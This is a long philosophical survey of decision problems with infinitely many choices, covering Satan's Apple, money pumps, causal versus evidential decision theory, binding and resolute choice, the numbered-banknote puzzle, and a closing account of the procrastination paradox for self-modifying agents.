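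The name comes from a comparison with ordinary intransitive preferences. Someone who prefers y to x, z to y and x to z can trade x for y, y for z and z for x, preferring what she gets each time. If she pays a little for each trade, she ends up with x again and less money. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump, and many treat being open to one as a sign of irrational preferences.

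Something similar could happen to Eve. Suppose she starts with every piece and the penalty for taking them all. She would pay one unit to exchange all this for piece 1 alone, since the exchange improves her position by 999.5 units before the payment. She would then pay half of what piece 2 is worth to add it, half of what piece 3 is worth to add that, and so on. If the trades speed up so that infinitely many fit into an hour, she ends the hour with every piece, outside the Garden, having paid 1¼ units.

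Kowalczyk (2020), in *Persons, Populations, and Value*, warns that the result of infinitely many acts can be unclear. If someone switches a lamp on and off infinitely often within an hour, the switches don't determine whether the lamp is on at the end. The result of Eve's trades is clearer, because after the first exchange she never gives a piece back.

Kowalczyk also describes a two-move pump. Eve chooses a plan, and Satan then offers her one improvement for a small fee. If she has chosen finitely many pieces, he offers another piece for half its value. She accepts, and so pays for a plan she could have chosen for free at the start. But this pump also works on anyone who may choose any number of days in Paradise and can then pay a little for one more. It requires only a preference for more days and a menu with no best option, so being vulnerable to it is poor evidence that someone's preferences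 are defective.

Bartha and colleagues find no obvious defect in Eve's preferences. They consider whether she could escape the pump by binding herself or by revising her expectations as she deliberates, and they conclude that if such solutions fail, money-pump arguments are invalid. This may go too far, because a finite pump might expose a fault even if an infinite one does not. Three exchanges bring the person with cyclic preferences back to x, so no assignment of utilities can represent what she prefers. Eve's plans do have utilities, given in the table above, and no finite number of exchanges that she prefers brings her back to where she started.

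### When a best plan must exist

A theorem from mathematical analysis guarantees a best plan if two conditions both hold, one on the menu of plans and the other on the plans' utility.

The menu must be compact, which Kowalczyk defines as meaning that every infinite sequence of options from it contains a subsequence that converges to an option on the menu. Finite menus are compact. Osborne's *Mathematical methods for economic theory* lists maximisation problems that have no solution, and their menus are not compact. In one, the agent maximises x over all the numbers from 0 upwards, and the sequence 1, 2, 3, … does not converge. In another, x must lie strictly between 0 and 1, and the sequence 0.9, 0.99, 0.999, … converges only to 1, which is not on the menu. Adding both endpoints to that menu makes it compact and gives it a best option.

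Eve's menu, by contrast, is already compact. Any infinite sequence of her plans must contain infinitely many that agree about piece 1, either all taking it or all refusing it. Infinitely many of those also agree about piece 2, infinitely many of those agree about piece 3, and so on. If we pick one plan at each stage, always further along the sequence than the last, the chosen plans eventually agree about each piece. They converge on the plan made up of those decisions, which is on the menu because Eve may take any pieces she likes.

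Utility must also be upper semicontinuous, meaning it never drops suddenly in the limit. More exactly, if a sequence of plans converges to a limit, the limiting plan must be worth at least as much as any value that the utilities in the sequence keep coming arbitrarily close to. Utility may still rise suddenly in the limit, so this condition is weaker than continuity. The second condition for an optimal stopping rule applies the same requirement to the rewards in each series of events.

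*Introduction to Mathematical Analysis I* states the theorem for sets of real numbers, where an upper semicontinuous function on a compact set has a maximum. We can represent Eve's plans as a compact set of real numbers by writing each plan as a decimal, with a 1 after the decimal point for each piece she takes and a 0 for each piece she refuses. Taking only the first three pieces is 0.111, and taking them all is 0.111…, or 1/9. Plans that agree on a long initial run of pieces have decimals that are close together.

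The proof starts with a sequence of plans whose utilities approach the supremum, or rise without limit if there is no finite supremum. Because the menu is compact, a subsequence converges to an available plan, A. Because utility can't drop in the limit, A is worth at least as much as the limit of the plans' utilities. Since A has a finite utility, the supremum must be finite. A reaches it, so A is a best plan.

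For Eve, only the last part of the proof fails. The plans to take the first n pieces have utilities that approach the supremum, 1, and they converge on the plan to take everything. Upper semicontinuity would require that plan to be worth at least 1, but it is worth −999. A similar drop occurs at every infinite plan. For example, the plans to take the first n odd-numbered pieces have utilities that approach 2/3, but taking all of them is worth about −999.33. No such drop occurs at a finite plan, because plans close to it differ from it only in later, small pieces and so are worth at most slightly more.

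Without the penalty, Eve's utility would be continuous, and taking the whole apple would be best. But even a tiny penalty makes her utility drop in the limit, which leaves her without a best plan. If leaving the Garden lowered her utility by only a thousandth of a unit, the whole apple would be worth 0.999, and she could do better by taking only the first ten pieces. Satan's argument would still fail, but she would lose almost nothing by following it, since her loss from taking everything depends on the size of the penalty.

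A best plan can exist without upper semicontinuity. If the apple's pieces are worthless after the tenth, there is a best plan, although utility still drops at some infinite plans. Kowalczyk reports a more exact result that T. Smith proved in 1974. For a transitive ranking in which any two options can be compared, every compact menu has a best option exactly when the ranking obeys what Kowalczyk calls transfinite transitivity: if ever better options converge on a limit, the limit is better than all of them. Eve's ranking breaks this principle because her ever larger finite collections converge on the whole apple, which she doesn't rank above them all.

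### Which outcomes are close to which

Kowalczyk wants to defend transfinite transitivity because it has uses elsewhere. In *Transfinitely Transitive Value*, Kowalczyk (2021) applies principles of this kind to population ethics, which compares worlds with different people, and argues that adding bad lives makes a world worse. In an example from Kowalczyk's earlier work, Zeno lives for 80 years and every moment of his life is bad. Cutting his life to 40 years would be better, cutting it to 20 better still, and so on. These worlds seem to converge on one in which Zeno never exists. If they do, that world is better than the one in which he suffers for 80 years.

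If Eve's preferences are reasonable, they look like a counterexample to the principle. Kowalczyk replies that Eve's plans may converge even though their outcomes don't. Suppose Eve has until one o'clock to take her pieces, and some magic removes her from the Garden at that time if and only if she has taken them all. Being outside the Garden is not the limit of being inside it with more and more apple, so the menu of outcomes is not compact and the principle does not apply. Kowalczyk thinks it plausible that Eve faces a dilemma in which every choice is wrong.

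In another version, each piece shortens her stay. After taking half the apple she must leave by half past one, after another quarter by a quarter past one, and so on. Her outcomes now seem to converge on having the whole apple outside the Garden. Kowalczyk attributes this result to her preferences. She will trade almost all her remaining time in the Garden for a sliver of apple, but also almost all the apple for a moment longer there.

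This criticism is fair to the Eve who trades away her time, but not to the original one. The original Eve can take a million pieces without losing a moment in the Garden, and she would never exchange the Garden for a sliver, because leaving would lower her utility by 1,000 units. Only Kowalczyk's point about outcomes is relevant to her, and it changes the description of the case more than the result. If we count plans as close when they agree about many pieces, her menu is compact but her utility drops in the limit. Counting staying and leaving as far apart makes her utility continuous, but her menu is then no longer compact, because her ever larger finite collections don't converge to any plan. Since she has no best plan, one of the theorem's two conditions has to fail on any measure of closeness.

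## Satan's Apple chosen piece by piece: whether a rational agent must lose

When Eve chooses all her pieces at once, she can disregard Satan's advice and take, say, the first ten. This is harder when she decides on one piece at a time. Suppose Satan offers her piece 1 now, piece 2 in half an hour, piece 3 a quarter of an hour after that, and so on, so she has answered every offer within an hour. Piece n is still worth 1/2ⁿ units, and taking infinitely many pieces still carries a penalty of 1,000 units. She knows all this from the start, and her preferences never change.

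Arntzenius and colleagues argue that what Eve should do depends on whether she can bind herself to a plan and how she expects each choice to affect her later ones, neither of which the story specifies.

### Three assumptions about Eve's later choices

If Eve can bind herself, she might commit at the start to taking the first million pieces and no others, which would leave her no further decisions to make. Since she could commit to any other plan instead, her problem is the same as when she chose all the pieces at once. None of these commitments is best, but she can pick a near-best one and stay in the Garden.

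Her commitment has to be extremely reliable, since by Dreier's point she would lose the Garden if she had even a tiny constant and independent chance of failing at each later piece. She would be fairly safe if the chance started at one in ten million and halved with each piece, because the chance of ever failing would then be at most two in ten million, and a few failures would only give her more apple. Mistakes helped Donald, because a single accidental refusal released him from Hell, but Eve has to refuse all but finitely many pieces.

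Now suppose that Eve cannot bind herself, but is confident that taking piece 1 would cause her to take every other piece and that refusing it would cause her to refuse them all. Taking piece 1 then leads to −999 and refusing it leads to 0, so she should refuse. Satan told her to hold her other choices fixed while she considered piece 1, which she can't do if that choice changes them. His argument therefore also needs the premise that her present choice doesn't influence her later ones.

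Arntzenius and colleagues hold that if Eve is certain of that premise at every offer, rationality requires her to take every piece. Taking this piece won't affect what she does about the later ones, and it gives her more apple. Even if she announces at the start that she will stop after a million pieces, she is free to change her mind when Satan offers the next one, and taking it is still better than refusing it.

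Donald had no pattern of choices in which each choice was right given the later ones. Eve has exactly one, which is to take every piece, since any pattern that leaves out a piece would be better with that piece added.

To make the conclusion easier to accept, Arntzenius and colleagues replace Eve with an infinite row of advisers who care only about her interests. Each sits in a separate cubicle and decides about one piece, at the same time as the others. Adviser 37 knows that his choice won't affect anyone else's. We can even imagine that all the others have already decided. By Satan's argument, he should take his piece whatever they have chosen, and so should every other adviser.

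The advisers want the same thing, so the disaster doesn't come from a conflict of interests. It couldn't happen with finitely many advisers, just as someone who switches to the dominant item in each category ends up with the best party outfit.

### What causal and evidential decision theory advise

The argument about adviser 37 assumes causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it would bring about. Its main rival, evidential decision theory, judges an act by how good the agent should expect things to be if she learned that she had performed it. Gallow, in *Escaping the Cycle*, defines both measures in terms of states that the agent's choice cannot affect. If P is her probability for a state K, and D is how much she desires to choose act X in that state, then

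evidential value of X = the sum over all K of P(K given X) × D(X in K)

causal value of X = the sum over all K of P(K) × D(X in K)

When Eve's choice about one piece has no influence on her other choices, the states are the possible patterns of those other choices. Taking piece n adds 1/2ⁿ to her utility in every state, so taking it has a higher causal value than refusing it, whatever probabilities she gives the states. Its evidential value may be lower. If taking a piece is evidence that raises her probability of taking infinitely many by even one percentage point, this lowers its evidential value by 10 units, while the whole apple is worth only 1.

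Philosophers disagree about what evidential decision theory recommends here. Arntzenius and colleagues note that if adviser 37 thinks he resembles the other advisers, refusing his piece should make him more confident that they are refusing theirs. An evidential decision theorist would count this as a reason to refuse, but Arntzenius and colleagues, as causal decision theorists, do not. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, stipulates that Eve regards her choices as evidentially independent, and concludes that causal and evidential decision theory both recommend taking every piece. Bales denies that evidential decision theory recommends this on a natural reading of the story, because taking one piece would give Eve strong evidence that she will take others. He allows that the two theories would agree in a more contrived version, but then we should trust our intuitions about the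 case less.

This is mostly a disagreement about Eve's beliefs. Bales's reading seems more natural, since Eve is one person answering nearly the same question again and again. The independence Meacham stipulates also has to be very strict. Piece 20 is worth about a millionth of a unit. If we set aside any evidence about how much apple she will get later, then under evidential decision theory she should take it only if doing so raises her probability of losing the Garden by less than about one in a billion. The limit is lower for later pieces.

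### Unlucky or irrational

Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that rational people in situations like Eve's are punished "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind". Philosophers already knew that binding can help someone who expects her values to change. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he knew the Sirens would distort what he wanted. Eve's desires stay the same and she reasons perfectly throughout, but she would still need to bind herself to avoid the loss.

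One could say instead that each of her choices is rational but the sequence as a whole is irrational. Arntzenius and colleagues reject norms that apply only to whole sequences, because such norms could not motivate anyone. They think that people face particular decisions at particular times, and that someone who makes each one rationally has met every requirement that decision theory can impose.

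This reply is hard to dismiss in Eve's case. Suppose a critic tells her afterwards that her sequence of choices was irrational, and she asks which piece she should have refused. If she had refused only piece 1, she would still have lost the Garden and had half a unit less apple. Refusing any other single piece, or even the first million together, would also have left her with less apple and no Garden. To stay, she had to refuse infinitely many pieces, and she could never refuse more than one at a time. Still, the reply shows only that the critic cannot blame any single choice. A way of choosing may still be open to criticism when its followers can see from the start where it will lead them.

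Gallow defends causal decision theorists in a similar way, but his example has only two decisions. There are three boxes, A, B and C, and someone has predicted which one you will end up with. Each prediction is right 80 per cent of the time. If the prediction was A, B holds $100 and C holds a bill for $100. If it was B, C holds the money and A the bill, and if it was C, A holds the money and B the bill. You tell an assistant to fetch A. The assistant then removes C as an option and offers to switch you to B for $60. On the causal measure, B is now worth $70 more than A, however likely you think you are to switch, so you pay. But you could have had B for nothing by asking for it at the start and refusing to switch. The assistant makes a similar offer whichever box you name first. Anyone who plays repeatedly and always pays will lose an average of $60 each time.

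Gallow advises causal decision theorists to treat this as a tragedy of the commons within one person. An agent who cannot bind herself can ruin her own prospects, just as herders who each act rationally can ruin a shared pasture. He admits that she can't blame poor opportunities, because someone who never paid to switch would do better in the same environment.

So a series of choices that causal decision theory approves can lead to a predictable loss even when there are finitely many decisions and a maximum exists. But Gallow's case relies on a predictor whose forecasts are correlated with the agent's choices. Eve's case involves no predictor, and the infinite number of pieces makes her loss possible.

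### Other failures that the same defence would excuse

Meacham thinks that the defence of Eve proves too much. He takes it to rest on what he calls the Binding Principle, which says that a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. He distinguishes two meanings of "binding". An agent might have extra acts, each of which takes her straight to the outcome of a whole plan. Or she might have only the ordinary acts, but enough willpower to carry out whatever she plans. The Binding Principle needs the first meaning. Willpower alone would not help someone who always follows standard decision theory, because she couldn't carry out a plan that the theory requires her to abandon.

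He then applies the principle to Newcomb's problem. A nearly perfect predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if she expected you to take only that box, and nothing if she expected you to take a second box as well. The second box always holds $1,000. Causal decision theorists take both boxes, since their choice can't change what is inside, and they usually get $1,000. Evidential decision theorists take only the closed box, usually get a million, and can ask the causal decision theorists, "Why aren't you rich?"

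One answer is that evidential decision theorists also end up poor in some cases. In Allan Gibbard and William Harper's version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent. Followers of evidential and causal decision theory will both take the two boxes, and the predictor will foresee this, so they will get $1,000. Someone who would take one box whatever she saw would get a million.

In an example from Arntzenius, the Yankees have a 90 per cent chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells you whether you will win it. You would rather win $2 than $1, and rather lose $1 than $2, so an evidential decision theorist always bets on the Red Sox and can expect to lose $7 over the series. A causal decision theorist ignores the predictor, bets on the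 Yankees every time and can expect to gain $7.

But an evidential decision theorist who could bind herself would avoid both losses by committing before she saw the boxes or heard the prediction, so under the Binding Principle neither case counts against her theory. Binding doesn't always help the causal decision theorist in Newcomb's problem, since the predictor might have made the prediction before he was born. The principle that protects causal decision theory from Satan's Apple therefore removes two of its defences against the charge of poverty, one of them Arntzenius's own. How much this matters depends on how strong the charge was. *Richness and rationality* (Bales 2018) argues that the charge leads to deadlock between the two theories.

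The principle also excuses decision theories that recommend against their own use. Meacham considers agents who expect to keep the same values, learn from evidence in the normal way and follow their decision theory. If such an agent compares ways of making decisions, we might hope that her theory would rank among the best by its own standard. In Satan's Apple, causal decision theory doesn't, because by that standard a rule that has Eve take only the first 100 pieces is far better. This failure disappears if Eve can bind herself, since she could then commit to taking only those 100 pieces.

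His last application concerns a man who must go to either Damascus or Aleppo. Death has predicted which and is waiting there. As soon as the man decides on one city, he has evidence that Death is in it, and causal decision theory then favours the other. In a version by Reed Richter, the man starts in the desert, tired and thirsty, an hour from either city and five hours before nightfall, when jackals will eat anyone still outside. Each time he becomes more confident that he is going to one city, he turns towards the other, until he barely has time to reach the nearer one. He has spent four extra hours in the desert, as he could have predicted. If he could bind himself, he would walk straight to one of the cities, so the Binding Principle excuses this too.

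Meacham rejects the principle because giving an agent new options changes her decision problem. Eve would be safe if she could bind herself, but she would then be in a different situation. He accepts a weaker principle, that a bad result doesn't count against a decision theory if no theory could avoid it without binding. This doesn't help causal decision theory, because other rules would keep Eve in the Garden.

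He is right that binding changes the problem. But the argument for taking piece 37 did not depend on binding. It was that adviser 37 can affect only piece 37, and Eve is better off if the adviser takes it. Any other rule that avoids the disaster will, at some piece, require Eve to do something she knows is worse for her, given everything else she will do. Without the Binding Principle, causal decision theorists have to count Eve's loss as a drawback of their theory and weigh it against the drawback of such a rule.

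### Letting Eve's beliefs respond to her reasoning

In *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, Bartha, Barker and Hájek consider whether Eve might save herself by revising her beliefs about what she will do. In their model, she takes either exactly the first n pieces, for some n, or all of them, so once she refuses a piece, she stays in the Garden with what she has.

Eve could learn from her past choices. If she starts with any positive credence (degree of belief) that she will take every piece, that credence rises with each piece she takes and approaches 1. Suppose she starts with a credence of one in a million that she will never stop, and otherwise expects a fifty-fifty chance of taking each piece she reaches. After taking 20 pieces, she should be about 51 per cent confident that she will take them all, and after 30 pieces about 99.9 per cent. Long before then, the risk is too high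 for the small amount of apple at stake. By these figures, she should take five pieces and refuse the sixth.

But she can work this out in advance. Once she is sure that she will refuse piece 6, she is also sure that she won't take everything, so piece 5 carries no risk. If she expects to stop at piece 7 in any case, piece 6 carries no risk either, and she should take it. She also can't do the calculation if she is certain that she will never take piece 6, because ordinary conditional probability doesn't define what she should believe on the supposition that she does.

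Bartha and colleagues therefore turn to Skyrms's method of repeatedly revising beliefs and expected utilities. For each piece, let qₙ be Eve's credence that she would take piece n if she had taken all the earlier ones. These credences are defined even for pieces she is sure she will never reach. If she takes piece n, her credence that she will then take all the rest is the product

qₙ₊₁ × qₙ₊₂ × qₙ₊₃ × …

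She uses this to calculate the expected utility of taking piece n and of refusing it. She then raises qₙ if taking is better, lowers it if refusing is better, and repeats the process. Her beliefs are in equilibrium when another round would leave them unchanged.

The exact rule comes from evolutionary game theory. It multiplies qₙ by the ratio of the expected utility of taking piece n to the average expected utility of the two acts, with each act weighted by how likely Eve thinks it is. The rule works only if all utilities are positive, so Bartha and colleagues first add 1,001 to each of Eve's utilities.

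They prove that in every equilibrium each qₙ is either 0 or 1. The proof uses the chances of refusal, 1 − qₙ. If these have an infinite sum, the product above is zero for every n. Eve is then sure that taking a piece won't lead her to take all the rest, so taking it is better. Any credence strictly between 0 and 1 will rise, so it wasn't in equilibrium. If the chances of refusal have a finite sum, the product approaches 1 as n grows. From some piece onwards, taking is almost sure to lead to disaster, so refusing is better. Any credence below 1 will then fall, so in equilibrium all these later credences must be exactly 1. If any of the finitely many earlier pieces have credences strictly between 0 and 1, every credence after the last such piece is 0 or 1. Eve is then certain whether taking that piece would lead her to take all the rest, so one act is better and the credence must move.

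Deliberation doesn't always produce certainty. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) describes a similar procedure, due to James Joyce, for Carl, the man avoiding Death, who slightly prefers staying in Damascus. His credences settle at 50.05 per cent for Damascus and 49.95 per cent for Aleppo. At that point the small advantage of staying exactly balances the slightly higher chance that Death is in Damascus, whereas Eve has no such balancing point.

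Some of the equilibria are good for her. In one, she is certain that she will take the first ten pieces and refuse the next, so a causal decision theorist whose beliefs are in equilibrium can stay in the Garden. But every assignment of 0s and 1s is an equilibrium, including the one in which she is certain to take everything, so being in equilibrium doesn't require her to stop at any particular piece, or to stop at all.

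It is also doubtful that these equilibria are stable for good reasons. The rule can't move a credence of 0, since multiplying 0 by anything gives 0, and it can't move a credence of 1 either. As Bartha and colleagues observe, Eve might be sure that she would refuse both piece i and some later piece j. Taking piece i is then better, since she would stop at j anyway, but her credence in taking it remains 0. No assignment of 0s and 1s gives the better act a credence of 1 at every piece, for the same reason that no pattern of choices was right for Donald on every evening.

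Eve may also reach the wrong equilibrium if she starts with an open mind. Suppose every qₙ starts at 0.9. She is then certain that she will refuse some piece, so taking each piece is better than refusing it, and every credence rises. The first round of deliberation raises q₁ from 0.9 to about 0.90008, and it raises the later credences even less because later pieces are worth less. After any finite number of rounds, the credences for very late pieces are still close to 0.9, so she remains certain that she will refuse some piece. But each credence approaches 1 as the rounds continue, so in the limit she is certain that she will take every piece.

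The model also does not resolve the case in which her present choice has no influence on her later ones. In the model, refusing one piece means refusing all the later ones. Without that link, taking a piece is always better, and deliberation can only raise her credences. Bales notes that Bartha and colleagues find it unclear whether their discussion applies to every version of the puzzle.

### Whether the loss counts against causal decision theory

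Bales grants for the sake of argument that causal decision theory tells Eve to take every piece and that the appeal to binding fails, but he denies that her loss counts against the theory. He points out, as in Jacob's case, that every sequence open to the agent is worse than some other sequence. Taking the first ten pieces, for example, is worse than taking the first eleven. If that were enough to make a sequence irrational, no decision theory could help Eve.

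A critic might reply that what matters is whether Eve ends up worse off than she started. Taking ten pieces leaves her better off, and taking them all leaves her far worse off. Bales thinks this reply gives too much weight to the status quo, and he sees no reason to condemn knowingly losing what you have while excusing knowingly missing what you could have had. He seems right, because if Satan paid Eve 2,000 units just for playing, she would come out ahead even after losing the Garden, yet taking every piece would be just as foolish.

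The critic would do better, however, to ask how much Eve gives up. Her utilities have a finite supremum of 1. Taking the first ten pieces falls short of it by 1/1024, and taking everything falls short by 1,000. Every plan misses the supremum, so Eve can't reasonably be condemned just for missing it, but the critic can reasonably condemn her for missing it by 1,000 when she could have come within a thousandth. Bales's argument shows that being worse than some alternative is not enough to make a sequence irrational, but it doesn't rule out other ways of telling the sequences apart.

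His second defence is that a pragmatic argument assumes we can assess whole sequences of choices for rationality. Anyone who agrees with Arntzenius and colleagues that only single choices are rational or irrational will reject the argument. A critic of causal decision theory must therefore defend norms for whole sequences, as well as a standard that distinguishes taking ten pieces from taking them all.

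### Keeping to a plan

According to theories of resolute choice, a rational agent can decide on a plan and keep to it even when another act has a higher expected utility at the time. Meacham attributes such theories to Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen. If Eve has planned to stop after a million pieces, these theories require her to refuse the next one. This takes a different view of what makes an act rational, but no extra acts.

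Meacham proposes his own rule, cohesive decision theory, which does not depend on willpower or past plans. It requires an agent to do what she would have bound herself to do, judged by her initial beliefs and values. Since no strategy is best for Eve, he lets her follow any strategy that comes close enough to the supremum. This rule is weaker than resolute choice. If "close enough" means within a thousandth of a unit, no piece after the ninth is either required or forbidden, so she can keep taking pieces for ever without breaking the rule. Meacham acknowledges that the rule only permits her to stop, whereas the resolute theories require her to stop if she has planned to. Vallentyne's agent had the same difficulty when she judged whether each act, rather than each strategy, was good enough.

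A resolute Eve does much better than one who follows causal decision theory, and gives up very little. But if she plans to stop after a million pieces, she can ask what she gains by refusing the next one, since taking it makes no difference to whether she keeps the Garden, whatever she does later. A defender of resoluteness can reply that she could use the same excuse for every later piece, and that if she accepts it once she will keep accepting it. That is a good reason to refuse if her choice now influences her later choices, but in the case without influence she is certain that it doesn't.

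So resolute choice works best for an agent whose plans govern what she does later. Such an agent can influence her later choices, because deciding to be resolute is a way of causing herself to refuse further pieces. Dreier's point applies to her resolve as much as to any other commitment.

Eve could manage without a plan if she were willing to ignore very small gains, as in Yudkowsky's offer. If she refused every piece worth less than a thousandth of a unit, she would give up only 1/512 of a unit in total. She can apply this rule to each piece separately, without committing to later choices or assuming anything about them. Whatever positive threshold she picks, only finitely many pieces can meet it, because the whole apple is worth just 1 unit. The rule would fail if every piece were worth a full unit, as in Donald's case. A strict maximiser can't adopt it even for the original apple, because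 each refusal gives up a small but certain gain.

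## Banknotes, buttons and repeated answers: infinitely many decisions with a best plan

Donald, the coin player and Eve all face infinitely many decisions, and none of them has a best plan, so their cases can't show which of these two facts explains their losses. Two readers of Armstrong's LessWrong post disagreed about this. One blamed the infinitely many decisions, because the expected utility of an endless series of choices need not equal the sum of what each choice contributes. The other blamed the missing maximum, writing that problems with infinitely many decisions and a maximum are easy to think of, and that none of those that came to mind was paradoxical or even difficult.

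The reply works only if every case with a maximum is harmless. Some are, such as the one where an agent picks up half a unit, then a quarter, then an eighth and so on, but Barrett and Arntzenius had published an apparent exception in 1999.

### Numbered banknotes

A bank has an infinite stack of dollar bills numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a trader starts with no money. At trade n she can either take one bill from the top of the stack, or take 2ⁿ⁺¹ bills from the top and then hand back the lowest-numbered bill she holds, which the bank destroys. She therefore gains $1 or $3 from the first trade, $1 or $7 from the second, and $1 or $15 from the third. Suppose the trades speed up so that infinitely many fit into an hour.

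| Trades made | Bills held if she always takes one | Bills held if she always takes the larger profit | Lowest number among the latter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 25 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 4,082 | 11 |
| all | infinitely many | none | – |

After any finite number of trades, the larger profits have put her ahead. But she hands back bill 1 at the first trade, bill 2 at the second, and so on, so by the end of the hour she has handed back every bill. If she had taken one bill each time, she would own the whole stack.

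If she mixes the two options, the result depends only on whether she takes the larger profit infinitely often. If she does, she ends with nothing, because each bill has only finitely many lower-numbered bills ahead of it and so is eventually returned. If she takes the larger profit only finitely often, even a million times, she loses finitely many bills and keeps infinitely many. Infinitely many plans therefore give her a best outcome.

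The puzzle arises even when the infinite fortune has finite utility. *A Short Note on the Infinite Decision Puzzle* (García Fronti, 2008) reports a variant from *Why the Infinite Decision Puzzle is Puzzling* (Arntzenius and Barrett, 2002) in which each extra bill adds less utility than the one before, and the whole stack has a finite utility. For example, m bills might be worth 1 − 1/2ᵐ and infinitely many bills 1. Utility then stays between 0 and 1. The trader can reach the maximum of 1, but if she takes the larger profit every time, she gets 0, the worst possible result.

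The trader isn't following step-by-step choice, so her case doesn't refute the reader who blamed the missing maximum, though it may seem to. If she holds all her other trades fixed, changing one can't affect whether she takes the larger profit infinitely often, so she should be indifferent at every trade. Her mistake is to count each profit as if she would keep it. Barrett and Arntzenius rightly conclude only that it isn't always rational to take the greatest possible profit on each transaction. Expected-utility maximisation doesn't require her to take those profits, but it doesn't require her to refuse them either, which is a separate problem.

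In the original story the trader doesn't know how many trades the bank will offer, so she may have no best plan. Suppose she thinks that the trades may go on for ever but may also stop after any finite number. She should take the larger profit for a while, in case they stop, and switch to single bills at some point, in case they don't. She can always improve such a plan by switching one trade later, but if she never switches and the trades go on for ever, she gets nothing, so no plan is best. If she knows that the trades will never stop, she does have a best plan.

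Arntzenius and colleagues retell the puzzle in a form that has no best plan even then. For a million dollars, the Bank of Russia sells Donald the right to infinitely many offers of ten roubles each. Whenever he accepts, he must burn the lowest-numbered rouble he has, and whenever he declines, nothing happens. His roubles behave like the balls in the jar, so he gains nine with each offer he accepts but has none left if he accepts infinitely many. The trader has a best plan because her cautious option brings her a bill that she will never have to give back, whereas Donald gains nothing by declining.

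### Whether the trader's final holdings are defined

In 2000 the journal *Theory and Decision* published two attempts to dissolve the banknote puzzle. According to García Fronti, Myron Pulier objected that the infinite sum of the trader's profits is not well defined, and Mark Machina objected that her situation at the end of the hour is not. Arntzenius and Barrett replied that both had misunderstood the puzzle, which involves tracing individual bills, each with a definite history, rather than adding up profits.

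Pulier's worry is easier to assess if we write out two ways of calculating her final holdings:

by trade: 3 + 7 + 15 + …, which grows without limit

by bill: (1 − 1) + (1 − 1) + (1 − 1) + … = 0

Each bill enters her possession once and leaves it once. Adding the same gains and losses in a different order gives a different total, so the sum alone can't determine what she has. The story favours the second calculation because it specifies where each bill goes. This supports the reader of Armstrong's post who warned against evaluating an endless series of decisions by adding up their separate contributions.

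Machina has a point. The rules cover only the trades, which all happen before the hour is up, so they don't logically settle what is true when it ends. García Fronti accepts this, citing the philosopher Paul Benacerraf, but argues that we can settle it by assuming that each bill moves along a continuous path and that its position approaches a definite limit. The jar of numbered balls needed a similar assumption. Arntzenius and Barrett describe a version in which the bills travel shorter and shorter distances, so that moving them all takes a finite amount of energy.

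The assumption matters, however. If nobody could tell one bill from another, as García Fronti suggests might happen under quantum mechanics, we would know only that the number of bills kept growing, and the trader might end up with infinitely many. The same would be true of an electronic balance. Anyone who doubts that such a world or a supertask is possible may prefer a case with no moving objects.

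### Fred's indifference

Arntzenius and colleagues give an example in a footnote. Fred must say "0" or "1" on each of infinitely many occasions, and he wins a big prize if he says "1" infinitely often. He can't bind himself to future answers, and he is always certain that his present answer won't influence his later ones. If the prize is worth 1 unit, that is the most he can get, and he can get it by always saying "1", by saying it every other time, or by saying it only after a million "0"s.

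On each occasion, Fred reasons that a single answer can't turn finitely many "1"s into infinitely many, so his answer makes no difference. He says "0" every time and wins nothing.

Unlike Donald, Fred hasn't overlooked his later choices. He could know from the start that he would say "0" for ever, and "1" would still be no better on any occasion. Each of his answers maximises expected utility, yet together they lose him a prize that he could have had without giving anything up. This is a stronger counterexample than the banknotes, because Fred really does follow step-by-step choice. The procedure allows him to follow the bad plan, though it doesn't lead him to it as it leads Eve.

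Arntzenius and colleagues say that the case is underdescribed because it doesn't specify whether Fred can form an intention at the start to say "1" every time, even if he can't make it irrevocable. They assume that forming this intention would make him more likely to say "1" infinitely often. If he has this ability and doesn't use it, he has made an irrational decision. If he lacks it, or forms the intention but is unlucky, none of his decisions was irrational.

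This seems right, but an intention that influences Fred's later answers helps him only by giving him a further decision, one that affects the result and about which he isn't indifferent. If his only choices are what to say on each occasion, Arntzenius and colleagues must accept that he can lose the prize without making any mistake. They note that people who accept norms for whole sequences can disagree, and refer to an analysis of this kind by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Such norms are more attractive here than in Eve's case, because Fred could have followed a norm requiring infinitely many "1"s without ever choosing a worse act, whereas Eve could keep the Garden only by refusing a piece that would have benefited her.

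Fred could also win by settling ties at random. By Dreier's point, even a tiny constant and independent chance of saying "1" on each occasion would win him the prize with probability one. The banknote trader would lose everything by settling ties this way, because the trader would take the larger profit infinitely often. Both are indifferent at every step, but Fred only has to keep saying "1" from time to time, while the trader must eventually stop taking the larger profit altogether.

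### Leaving the button for later

An agent can also miss a maximum by putting off a single task. Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* describes agents who must press a button at least once and who each prove that a successor will do it. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) gives a simpler version with one agent, a computer program whose goal is for someone to press the button, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, and if it does nothing, it faces the same choice at the next step.

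The agent reasons that if it doesn't press the button now, at the next step it will either press it or have found an argument that the button will get pressed anyway. In both cases the button gets pressed, so it sees no harm in waiting. The agent can reason this way at every step, so it waits for ever.

If a pressed button is worth 1 unit, every plan that leads to a press reaches the maximum of 1, and waiting for ever is worth 0. Unlike Fred, the agent relies on a false belief that it will press later. Waiting is as good as pressing only if that belief is true. If the agent knew that it would never press, pressing now would gain it a full unit.

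The belief that the button will get pressed is false at every step, but each step seems to support it because each version of the agent trusts the next. No version has a reason of its own to think that the button will get pressed. A deadline would provide one, since the last version would have to press and the earlier ones could rely on it.

Fallenstein and Soares were studying programs that rewrite themselves and accept a change only if they can prove it safe. To turn the bad argument into a formal proof, the agent needs an axiom that whatever its later version proves is true. If both versions use the same axioms, those axioms then prove their own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently strong system that proves its own consistency is inconsistent, and therefore proves everything, including that the button will be pressed.

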